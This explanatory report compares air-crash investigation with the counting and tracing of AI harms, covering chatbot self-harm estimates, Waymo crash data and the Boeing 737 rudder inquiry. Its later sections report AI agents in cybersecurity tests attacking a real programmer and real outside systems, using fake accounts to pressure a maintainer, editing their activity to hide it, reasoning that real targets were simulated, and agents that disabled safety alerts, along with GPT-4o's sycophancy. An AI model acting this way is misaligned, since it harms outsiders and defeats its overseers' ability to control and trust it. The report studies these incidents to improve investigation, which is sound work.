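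Europe's rules for the largest general-purpose models already apply. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the July amendment also made the Office the sole supervisor of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. The scope of the reporting duty is less clear. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

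The American laws are narrower. New York's legislature first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version instead copies California's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". Wei and Heim also list duties in China and South Korea, which Mengesha and colleagues leave out, but China's rule requires companies to report "illegal content", and a model can produce a lot of illegal content without hurting anyone.

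These reporting rules do not yet give the public a count of incidents. The EU has no duty to combine or publish its reports, and California's emergency services office does not have to produce its first anonymised yearly summary until 2027. Calculating an incident rate also requires a measure of use, which incident reports do not provide. A regulator that received 40 reports one year and 80 the next would need to find out how much people had used the systems in each year to tell whether the rate had risen.

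### Which harms reach a database

Until then, researchers mostly rely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model, in a country where people don't speak English, that unfairly marks down applicants from certain postcodes. It could fail at any of them:

1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice a harm. Each applicant sees only their own rejection.
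2. **Attribution.** Someone has to recognise that AI was involved. The bank's letter may not mention a model.
3. **Recording.** A record has to exist and survive. The bank may overwrite its old scores.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who is willing to report it. The bank has good reasons to keep quiet.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report. Its contributors may not read the local newspaper.
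6. **Scope.** The report has to fit the database's definition. Editors may want a discrete event with a date.

The chances of passing each filter multiply, so modest differences at each one produce a large bias. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter and a quiet one has a 50 per cent chance. About 53 per cent of dramatic harms will reach the database, but only 1.6 per cent of quiet ones. If the two kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 dramatic cases for every quiet one. The percentages are invented, but they show why we can learn so little from the database about which harms are most common.

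A database that always caught 2 per cent of cases could still reveal a trend, but these filters change over time. After the Raine family sued OpenAI, reporters were much more likely to ask whether a person who had died had been using a chatbot. More cases could then pass the second filter even if chatbots were doing no more harm than before.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid the filters for one kind of harm. They asked how many conversations there are each year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

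The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but only six of the 12 were about individual people. Three were about safety tests, and three were broader stories, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Matches in the OECD monitor rose from eight to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

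They then estimated the real totals from published company data. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, about 18 per cent of them in the United States. Dividing the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic gives the number of Americans who used any chatbot in a week, which rose from 34 million to 243 million. OpenAI had said that about 0.15 per cent of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to the American users of all chatbots, and adding up the weeks, gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

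Finally, the researchers estimated how many of these conversations went badly. They inferred from OpenAI's published tests that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60 per cent of them until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated bad responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
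| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The database entries rose sixfold while the estimated failure rate fell by almost half. The paper inverts the fraction in the last calculation, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55 instead of 1.7/3 ≈ 0.57. This error doesn't change the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation.

It does depend on a good many assumptions:

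- The 0.15 per cent figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, was right for every week of both years.
- Users of Gemini, Character.AI and other chatbots raise the subject as often as ChatGPT users do, and Americans as often as everyone else.
- Each such user has one relevant conversation a week.
- Explicit signs of planning or intent are a good guide to all conversations about self-harm, including those in which people only hint at it.
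- OpenAI's test results, which came from deliberately challenging conversations, also hold for ordinary ones.
- Other companies' chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT, and improved at the same time.

The fall from 60 to 33 per cent does not depend on the 0.15 per cent figure, which looks like the least reliable number in the estimate. If the true figure were 0.3 per cent throughout, the number of conversations and the number of bad responses would both double, and the rate would stay the same. The figure matters for anyone quoting the counts in the millions.

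The fall in the rate comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests. The researchers assumed the 60 per cent figure for 2024 at the start, so it is not a finding. It is probably too high for ordinary conversations, because a model that fails most of the hard cases may handle the easy ones well. It may be too low for very long conversations, in which models' safeguards tend to weaken. The suicides that led to lawsuits often followed thousands of messages, and a method that treats every conversation alike could miss a problem concentrated in very long ones.

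The yearly totals also don't show how the number of bad responses changed during 2025. The same inputs, applied month by month, give roughly 640,000 bad responses in July and 120,000 in November. If the inputs are right, the number was falling steeply by the end of the year, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. That trend is much more useful to a regulator than a comparison of the two yearly totals.

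Mengesha and colleagues tested the uncertainty in their results with a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Exposure rose while the rate fell in 59 per cent of runs, both rose in 10 per cent, and nearly all the rest were inconclusive. The simulation may overstate the uncertainty because it treats the errors as independent. The researchers calculated the number of bad responses from the number of conversations, so many of the errors would cancel.

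### Driverless cars

Driverless cars use AI too, and people count their crashes much as they count plane crashes. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, and it publishes the reports. The law does not provide the mileage needed to calculate crash rates, and NHTSA warns that its crash data are not adjusted for how far each company's cars have driven. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest US operator, publishes its own mileage. In a February 2026 post that Mengesha and colleagues cite, it announced that its cars had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously.

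Waymo also reported that, over 96 million miles up to June 2025, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 80 per cent fewer crashes with any injury. People have argued over whether this comparison is fair, mostly on four grounds.

Companies must report minor scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage, and 32 per cent of those with injuries, go unreported. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate in its comparison. If the estimate is too high, the adjustment overstates Waymo's advantage, but even without any adjustment the 80 per cent reduction would still be about 71 per cent.

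The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and old cars with poor brakes. Someone deciding whether to replace ordinary traffic with Waymos should want that average. Someone asking whether the software drives as well as it should might prefer a comparison with a sober, attentive driver in a new car. If such a driver had half the average rate of serious crashes, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would fall from 91 per cent to 82 per cent.

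Waymo's miles may differ from human drivers' miles, because Waymo chooses where and when its cars operate, and for years it kept passengers off freeways. Comparing the two within the same cities and on similar roads removes much of this problem, but not all of it. A Waymo on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person in it.

Waymo produces most of this evidence itself. The insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check. Working with Waymo, it found 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers would have had. Insurance claims also reflect who was liable, which a count of crashes does not. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. A crash count would include this as a fatal crash involving a driverless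 car, although it is hardly evidence about how the Waymo drives.

The evidence on injuries is strong enough to withstand these objections, but 200 million miles is too few to draw a firm conclusion about deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to have only two or three deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than they are would still have about a one in eleven chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

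Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors' cars are. Tesla's crash reports are hard to check because the company has had the crash descriptions withheld as confidential. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million fine.

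Still, people can argue about Waymo's safety in this much detail only because both the number of crashes and the exposure are known. Using AI doesn't in itself prevent anyone from measuring a failure rate. A car crash leaves damage, an insurance claim and often a police report, whether a human or an AI was driving, and a century of human crashes provides a rate for comparison. A chatbot's bad reply leaves only a transcript, which usually nobody but the user and the company can read.

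Exposure is easier to measure for chatbots than for cars. Road authorities have to estimate how far people drive, but OpenAI's servers handle every conversation, so the company could already publish a monthly total. A law could require that total without settling what counts as harm.

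## Tracing a crash to its causes

To learn what to change when an accident rate rises, investigators have to trace individual accidents to their causes. This is much easier in aviation because a crash usually leaves wreckage, and most airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash.

### Reading the wreckage

On 8 September 1994, USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into a wooded hillside near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US accidents, took four and a half years to determine why. Its report, *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999), describes the investigation.

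Investigators begin by mapping where each piece fell. If an aircraft breaks up in the air, the parts that came off first usually lie well back along the flight path. Most of Flight 427, including all its flight controls, lay within 350 feet of the main crater, so the aircraft was probably whole when it hit the ground. The fire after the crash presumably carried up the insulation and a passenger's business card that were found more than two miles away. They were sooty and lay downwind, and a golfer saw blackened insulation falling about two minutes after he heard the crash.

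Investigators can also learn from broken metal how it failed. Fatigue cracks grow a little with each load, which often leaves fine parallel lines on the fracture surface, whereas a single overload stretches the metal and tears it. The recovered rudder cables from Flight 427 had snapped under overload, and they were kinked about every 20 inches, roughly the spacing of the floor beams. The cables had broken as a result of the crash and had not caused it.

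The investigators then laid out the wings and fuselage on a hangar floor. British colleagues who had reconstructed the Boeing 747 bombed over Lockerbie came to help and found no sign of an explosion. Witnesses had reported large flocks of migrating birds, so investigators examined parts of the aircraft under ultraviolet light. One stain on the wing glowed, but an ornithologist at the Smithsonian Institution found no trace of a bird in it. After two months, the investigators had ruled out many causes but had not confirmed one.

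### Flight recorders

The Comet investigators had no recordings. David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, had been thinking about the Comet when he proposed in 1954 that airliners should store the crew's conversation and some instrument readings in a device that would survive a crash. His prototype stored about four hours of both on steel wire. Other people had already built data recorders, so the main novelty was recording voices. Australian officials were unenthusiastic at first, and the air force reportedly expected the recordings to contain more swearing than explanation. In 1960 an airliner crashed at Mackay in Queensland, killing 29 people, and an inquiry could not find the cause. Australia later became the first country to require voice recorders. The United States required data recorders on high-flying airliners from 1958 and voice recorders from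 the 1960s.

Early American data recorders scratched a few readings, such as altitude, airspeed and heading, into metal foil. Modern ones hold at least 25 hours of data. US rules require 88 kinds of reading on airliners built since 2002, and many newer aircraft store more than a thousand. The voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and from a cockpit microphone that picks up other noises, such as clicks, alarms and changes in engine sound.

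For decades, cockpit voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes of sound, and later models kept two hours. If an aircraft lands safely after an emergency, the recorder may record over the important audio before anyone switches it off. This happened in January 2024, after a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines jet. Europe has required 25-hour voice recorders on large new airliners since 2022. A 2024 US law also requires them on new airliners and gives airlines until 2030 to install them on older ones.

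Investigators need to put the flight data and the cockpit voice recording on one timeline. Data recorders log when a pilot presses the button to speak on the radio, and investigators can hear the same transmissions on the voice recording and on air traffic control's tapes. Once they match these up, they can tell what the aircraft was doing at each sound.

Three thumps sounded on Flight 427 within a second, just as the airspeed began to fluctuate. A Boeing 727 had passed the same place 69 seconds earlier, and an airliner's wingtips leave a wake of two spinning columns of air. In 1995 the investigators had pilots fly a 737 through the smoke-marked wake of a 727 about 150 times. The thumps turned out to be the sound of the aircraft hitting the core of one of these columns, according to the FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7*. The test aircraft survived every encounter, so the wake alone could not explain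 the crash.

### The Boeing 737 rudder

Flight 427's recorder stored the aircraft's heading but not the position of its rudder, the hinged surface on the tail that swings the nose left or right. The heading had begun to swing left at about five degrees per second, and engineers worked backwards from this to the rudder movement that would produce such a turn. All the parties, including Boeing, accepted that the rudder had swung as far left as it could go against the airflow, but they disagreed about whether a pilot or a fault had moved it.

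Another 737 had crashed in a similar way. On 3 March 1991 United Flight 585 was approaching Colorado Springs when it rolled to the right and hit the ground about ten seconds later, killing all 25 people aboard. Pilots had reported odd rudder movements twice in the previous week, but the hydraulic unit that moved the rudder was too badly burned to test. Investigators found faults in the rudder system, but these seemed too weak to overpower the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. The other main possible cause was a rotor, a horizontal whirl of air that can form near mountains. In December 1992 the NTSB announced that it could not explain the crash.

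Later measurements made a rotor a less likely cause. Simulations suggested that a rotor would have to spin at about 0.6 radians (34 degrees) per second to make a 737 extremely hard to control. In early 1997 researchers measured the winds around Colorado Springs and found no rotor spinning faster than 0.05 radians per second. The winds were two to three times stronger on the day of the crash, but tripling the fastest measured speed gives only a quarter of the speed needed.

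On 9 June 1996 a third 737, Eastwind Flight 517, suddenly swung and rolled to the right near Richmond, Virginia. The crew regained control and landed, and nobody was hurt. The captain told investigators that he had "stood pretty hard" on the left pedal, and that it felt stiff and didn't seem to respond normally. He first estimated that the aircraft had banked by 25 to 30 degrees, but the data recorder showed 10 to 15. The aircraft had worn wiring and a badly adjusted yaw damper, a device that makes small automatic rudder corrections, so a stuck valve was not the only possible explanation.

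| Flight | Deaths | Kinds of data recorded | Cockpit sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 585, 1991 | 25 | 5 | Recovered |
| USAir 427, 1994 | 132 | 13 | Recovered |
| Eastwind 517, 1996 | 0 | 11 | Overwritten after the event |

None of the three data recorders stored the position of the rudder or its pedals, which would have helped greatly to show whether the pilots or the machinery had moved the rudder.

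Investigators suspected the valve that directs hydraulic fluid to the rudder. It has two metal slides, one inside the other, and both move within a housing. In Flight 427's valve, the gap between the outer slide and the housing was as little as 0.00013 inches, about three thousandths of a millimetre. A United ground check in 1992 had already shown one way a jam could send the rudder in the wrong direction, but this could not have happened in Flight 585's valve because of its dimensions.

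Flight 427's valve had survived the crash, so the investigators could try to make it fail. It worked normally with gas in the hydraulic fluid, and under twice the load that the wake might have put on it. In other tests, they put chips of various materials into similar valves. The valves sheared almost all of the chips. The one hardened-steel chip that caused a jam left a mark, and Flight 427's valve had no such mark.

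In August and October 1996, investigators cooled Flight 427's valve to about −40°F and injected fluid at 170°F. This time the valve jammed, once for about five seconds. A new valve did not jam. The fluid data suggested that the outer slide had stuck to the housing and the inner slide had then travelled too far. Boeing's engineers found in further tests that a jam like this could make the rudder move in the opposite direction to the one the pilot wanted. A pilot who pushed harder on the pedal to correct the turn would only hold the rudder in the wrong place. When the investigators took Flight 427's valve apart again, they found that the jams had left no marks, so it could have jammed in flight without leaving any evidence.

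Boeing objected that the valve would never face such extremes in a real flight. Even a valve chosen for its unusually tight fit had jammed only when the fluid was at least 145°F hotter than the housing, and the difference in a test flight never exceeded 13 degrees. Boeing also argued, in a submission quoted in AVweb's *USAir 427*, that the NTSB should not call a theory a probable cause without conclusive evidence. The FAA thought no one had found a definitive cause.

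The NTSB disagreed, concluding in March 1999 that the rudder had "most likely" moved in the opposite direction to the pilots' command because the valve had jammed. The investigation was by then the longest aviation investigation in the NTSB's 32-year history, according to the agency. The main alternative was that a pilot had pressed the wrong pedal. To fit the data, he would have had to hold it down for more than 20 seconds, until the crash. In findings reproduced by the FAA (2022), the NTSB rejected this explanation based on how the crew behaved. In 2001 the NTSB revised its report on Flight 585 and attributed that crash to a rudder reversal too.

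The argument for changing the rudder held even though Boeing had a reasonable point about the temperatures and nobody has shown what would have jammed the valve in flight. The 737's designers had assumed that pilots could always use the ailerons to counter a rudder stuck at its limit. At Flight 427's speed, 190 knots with the flaps barely extended, the ailerons were only just strong enough to do this, and a small loss of speed made them too weak. Any fault that pushed the rudder to its limit could therefore be fatal.

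The FAA set up a board of engineers, which spent 14 months looking for such faults. Boeing then proposed a new rudder system, and in 2002 the FAA ordered airlines to install it by 2008, 17 years after the Colorado Springs crash. The new system has two separate hydraulic units, with a way to override either if it jams, and its valves are designed so that a jam can't reverse the rudder. This fix was much better targeted than the modifications to the Comet after Elba, because investigators had narrowed the problem to one part of the aircraft, even though they still disagreed about how it had failed.

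### Probable causes and contributing factors

The NTSB ends most of its reports with a "probable cause", often followed by contributing factors. Annex 13 defines causes as the actions, events or conditions that led to an accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The line between the two is partly a matter of judgement, and Australia's investigators list contributing factors without naming a probable cause.

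Flight 427 would probably have landed safely if it had missed the 727's wake, if the rudder had worked, or if it had been flying slightly faster. The FAA also emphasises that the pilots pulled the controls all the way back, which stalled the wings. Each of these causes has a different possible remedy. Controllers could space aircraft further apart, Boeing could redesign the valve, airlines could raise the minimum speed for manoeuvring, and pilots could practise recovering from a sudden roll. The NTSB asked for changes to the rudder and operating speeds, and in 1998 an industry group published a training guide on recovering from such upsets.

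A finding helps prevent crashes only if it identifies something people can change, and "pilot error" on its own rarely does. During the Second World War, some American bomber crews raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and looked almost the same. It was far easier to give them differently shaped knobs than to eliminate mistakes by pilots.

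### Malaysia Airlines Flight 370

A crash is much harder to trace to its causes if nobody can find the aircraft. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014, on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Military radar tracked it back across Malaysia. After that, the only evidence of its route was brief automatic exchanges with a satellite. Engineers used the delay in each signal to work out the aircraft's distance from the satellite, which put it somewhere on a long arc. Small shifts in frequency suggested that it had flown south.

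By 2018 search teams had covered more than 230,000 square kilometres of seabed in the southern Indian Ocean without finding the main wreckage or the recorders of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. Part of a wing and other debris had washed up on islands and beaches to the west. Malaysia's investigators reported that year that they could not determine why the aircraft disappeared, and could not rule out interference by someone other than the pilots.

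Investigators don't know what happened to Flight 370, but they could still find out why it was so hard to locate. International standards now expect airlines to track large airliners over the ocean at least every 15 minutes, and new airliners must automatically transmit their position every minute if they are in distress. The underwater beacons on recorders must last 90 days instead of 30. These measures won't prevent a similar loss, but they should make it easier to recover the recorders next time. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, search teams took nearly two years to raise its recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres. Investigators needed them to work out in detail how blocked speed sensors and the crew's reactions had led to a stall.

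### Air India Flight 171

Investigators can have the flight recorders and still not know what caused a crash. On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (Ryan, 2026) summarises what India's investigators published a month after the crash. Just after take-off, the fuel switches for the two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", about one second apart. One pilot asked the other about the cutoff, and the other said he had not done it. The switches later moved back to "run" and one engine began to recover, but the aircraft was too low to avoid crashing.

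The recorders showed investigators the immediate cause of the crash and when it occurred, almost to the second. They did not show whether someone had moved the switches on purpose or by mistake, or whether the equipment had failed. A cockpit camera might have settled this. The NTSB has recommended cameras for years, but pilots' unions oppose them, mainly over privacy.

There was some reason to suspect the switches, because the FAA had warned in 2018 that the locking feature on such switches might disengage. The FAA recommended inspections but did not require them, and Air India had not done them. After the crash the airline checked its 787s and 737s and found no problems. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism from the crashed aircraft, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India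 plane* (2026). The investigators were still examining the control module around it.

That makes a faulty lock less likely, but it does not show that a pilot cut off the fuel. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) reported that the investigators had also carried out a "psychological autopsy", an attempt to reconstruct a dead person's state of mind. The court filing that disclosed this did not identify the person. The captain's father has asked India's Supreme Court to order an independent investigation.

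As of late November 2026, more than five months past Annex 13's twelve-month target, India had not published a final report on the Air India 171 crash. *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026) reports that an October target for a draft had also passed. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was at its "fag end". James took him to mean that the report was two to three weeks away, but according to the Reuters account in Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026), he was only asking to adjourn the case for that long.

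A final report may not settle what caused a crash. In December 1997 a SilkAir 737 dived into a river in Indonesia, killing 104 people. Both recorders had stopped before the aircraft disappeared from radar, the voice recorder about six minutes before the data recorder. Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause. The NTSB thought the evidence pointed to a deliberate act by a pilot, but a Los Angeles jury later blamed the rudder valve. The NTSB had found no sign of a jam in that valve, though tests on Flight 427's valve had shown that it could jam without leaving any sign.

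### Late and unpublished reports

Many investigations are much less thorough than these. IATA found that only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met countries' obligations under the Chicago Convention, which includes Annex 13. The rest include reports that were late, incomplete or never made public, but IATA does not give separate figures. Its director general, Willie Walsh, also complained that some published reports lack clear recommendations.

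The regional figures range from 81 per cent in Russia and neighbouring states to 19 per cent in Africa. They measure whether countries finished their reports properly, which doesn't guarantee that the investigators were independent or right. African airlines average only about eight accidents a year, so the region's figure is based on a few dozen reports.

Still, 19 per cent is far below North America's 78 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. An airliner crash is as visible in Africa as in North America, and the metal breaks in the same way. More likely, some governments lack the staff, money or political will to finish the work. This supports Higgins and Macrae's emphasis on institutions, because other airlines learn very little from even an obvious crash if nobody publishes an explanation.

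## Tracing an AI failure to its causes

When an AI agent does something it shouldn't, investigators often have a fuller record than a flight recorder provides. The transcript records everything the system received, wrote and did, including the reasoning the model wrote before each action, and can cover thousands of actions. That is usually enough to establish what the system did, but investigators need experiments to find out which conditions triggered the behaviour. Often nobody, including the company that trained the model, can say why training left it disposed to behave that way.

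### An attack on a real programmer

In July 2026 one of the UK AI Security Institute's tests went wrong. The institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, had asked several models to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. To measure their full ability, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

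AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes what the transcripts showed. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

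AISI could immediately list some conditions that likely contributed. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The transcript suggested another explanation, that Mythos 5 mistook real people for fictional ones. It had called its targets "personas", as if AISI had invented them for the exercise. If it attacked only because of that mistake, the remedy would be to tell models more clearly who is real.

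### Replaying the incident

AISI was able to test this explanation with replays, in which investigators run an AI system again from a recorded situation, often with one condition changed. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

During a long task, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code, edited it and let the model continue. A simulator with no internet access generated the responses from GitHub and other sites, so the replays could not hurt anyone.

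The researchers first replaced misleading words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

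The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. Given about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Given all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in each of the 25 replays. Mistaken identity therefore can't be the main explanation.

An explicit order had much more effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in three replays out of 25. The drop is far too large to be chance, but three is still worrying for such a plain instruction.

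Mythos 5 was the most persistent attacker, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it more often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its behaviour.

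Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 most often argued that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human programmers' projects also contain one. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed the environment was fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. If the model had simply been careless, some of its mistakes should have led it towards the conclusion that the maintainer was real. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tends towards conclusions that let it carry on with its task.

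Replays give AI investigators an advantage over aviation investigators, who cannot re-fly a crash. The RAE could test another Comet in a water tank, and the NTSB could chill Flight 427's valve until it jammed, but nobody could rerun a flight 25 times with the same crew and change one thing.

Boeing's objection that the valve test's conditions were unrealistic also has some merit here. GitHub's responses in the replays were simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason. The replays also began with the attack already under way, so they can't show why the agent thought of it.

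### Anthropic's four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation.

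In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. By then it had replayed three of the incidents with various changes and found that the models differed in what they responded to.

| Model and incident | What the researchers changed | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package | Added signs that the internet was real | It took the next step about as often as before |
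| Mythos 5 | Added a line saying outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
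| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | It acted in 23%, almost always only to read pages or data |
| An internal research model, which broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down | Offered an approved way to abandon the task | It gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone |

Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but attacked it because it assumed it had permission. A clear notice might well have stopped it. The research model might never have attacked anyone if the test had let it give up. An investigator who knew only about the three break-ins could easily have recommended the same fix for all of them.

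Mythos 5 is harder to deal with. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, signs that the internet was real raised the share in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays, with or without those signs. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent if the model had taken three more turns since. This may partly explain why AISI's 16 clarifications, which sat in a long summary, had little effect, while a single blunt line in Anthropic's replays had a large one.

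Replays can also show whether an outcome was lucky. The research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. Investigators cannot replay Eastwind Flight 517 to find out how often its crew would have regained control of their 737.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the abort command did not work. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into someone else's machine. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely, partly because the company found it later.

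### Why training produced the behaviour

Investigators need to look at a model's training to explain its disposition, and usually only the developer can do that. Anthropic examined how it had trained Mythos 5 and found no definitive root cause.

It looked mainly at reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An automated check flagged mild cases of Mythos 5 arguing its way past rules in 3.4 per cent of attempts early in this stage and 2.0 per cent near the end. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to argue this way, such arguments should have become more common.

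Anthropic found that in about 0.025 per cent of attempts, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website was fake. The websites were in fact fake, and many of the tasks were faulty and had no proper solution. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Anthropic probably made matters worse by releasing a version of Mythos 5 that had not practised on tasks designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It had also trained a version with those tasks, but chose the one without them because staff found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly lower. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake.

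To check, Anthropic took a half-trained copy of the model and trained it with more tasks of this kind. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the new copy's median score was 2, compared with 4 for the released Mythos 5. The experiment gives engineers something to change, but it doesn't explain where the biased reasoning came from. The FAA likewise ordered a new rudder system for the 737 without a full explanation of what had gone wrong.

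OpenAI faced a similar puzzle after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

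Problems like this are easy to miss when engineers test changes one at a time. Three changes, each included or left out, make seven possible new models, and testing each change separately covers only three. OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small user trial went well, perhaps because people like agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

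OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company could test it by retraining the model with different combinations of the changes, but its account describes no such experiment. It could end the problem without one by restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

In October 2026, OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behavior, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026).

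### What investigators need on file

In 2017, before agents like these existed, Bristol robot ethicist Alan Winfield and Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system should carry an "ethical black box". Like a flight data recorder, it would continuously store what the machine's sensors detected and relevant information about its internal state. They thought investigators would need this to find out how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it.

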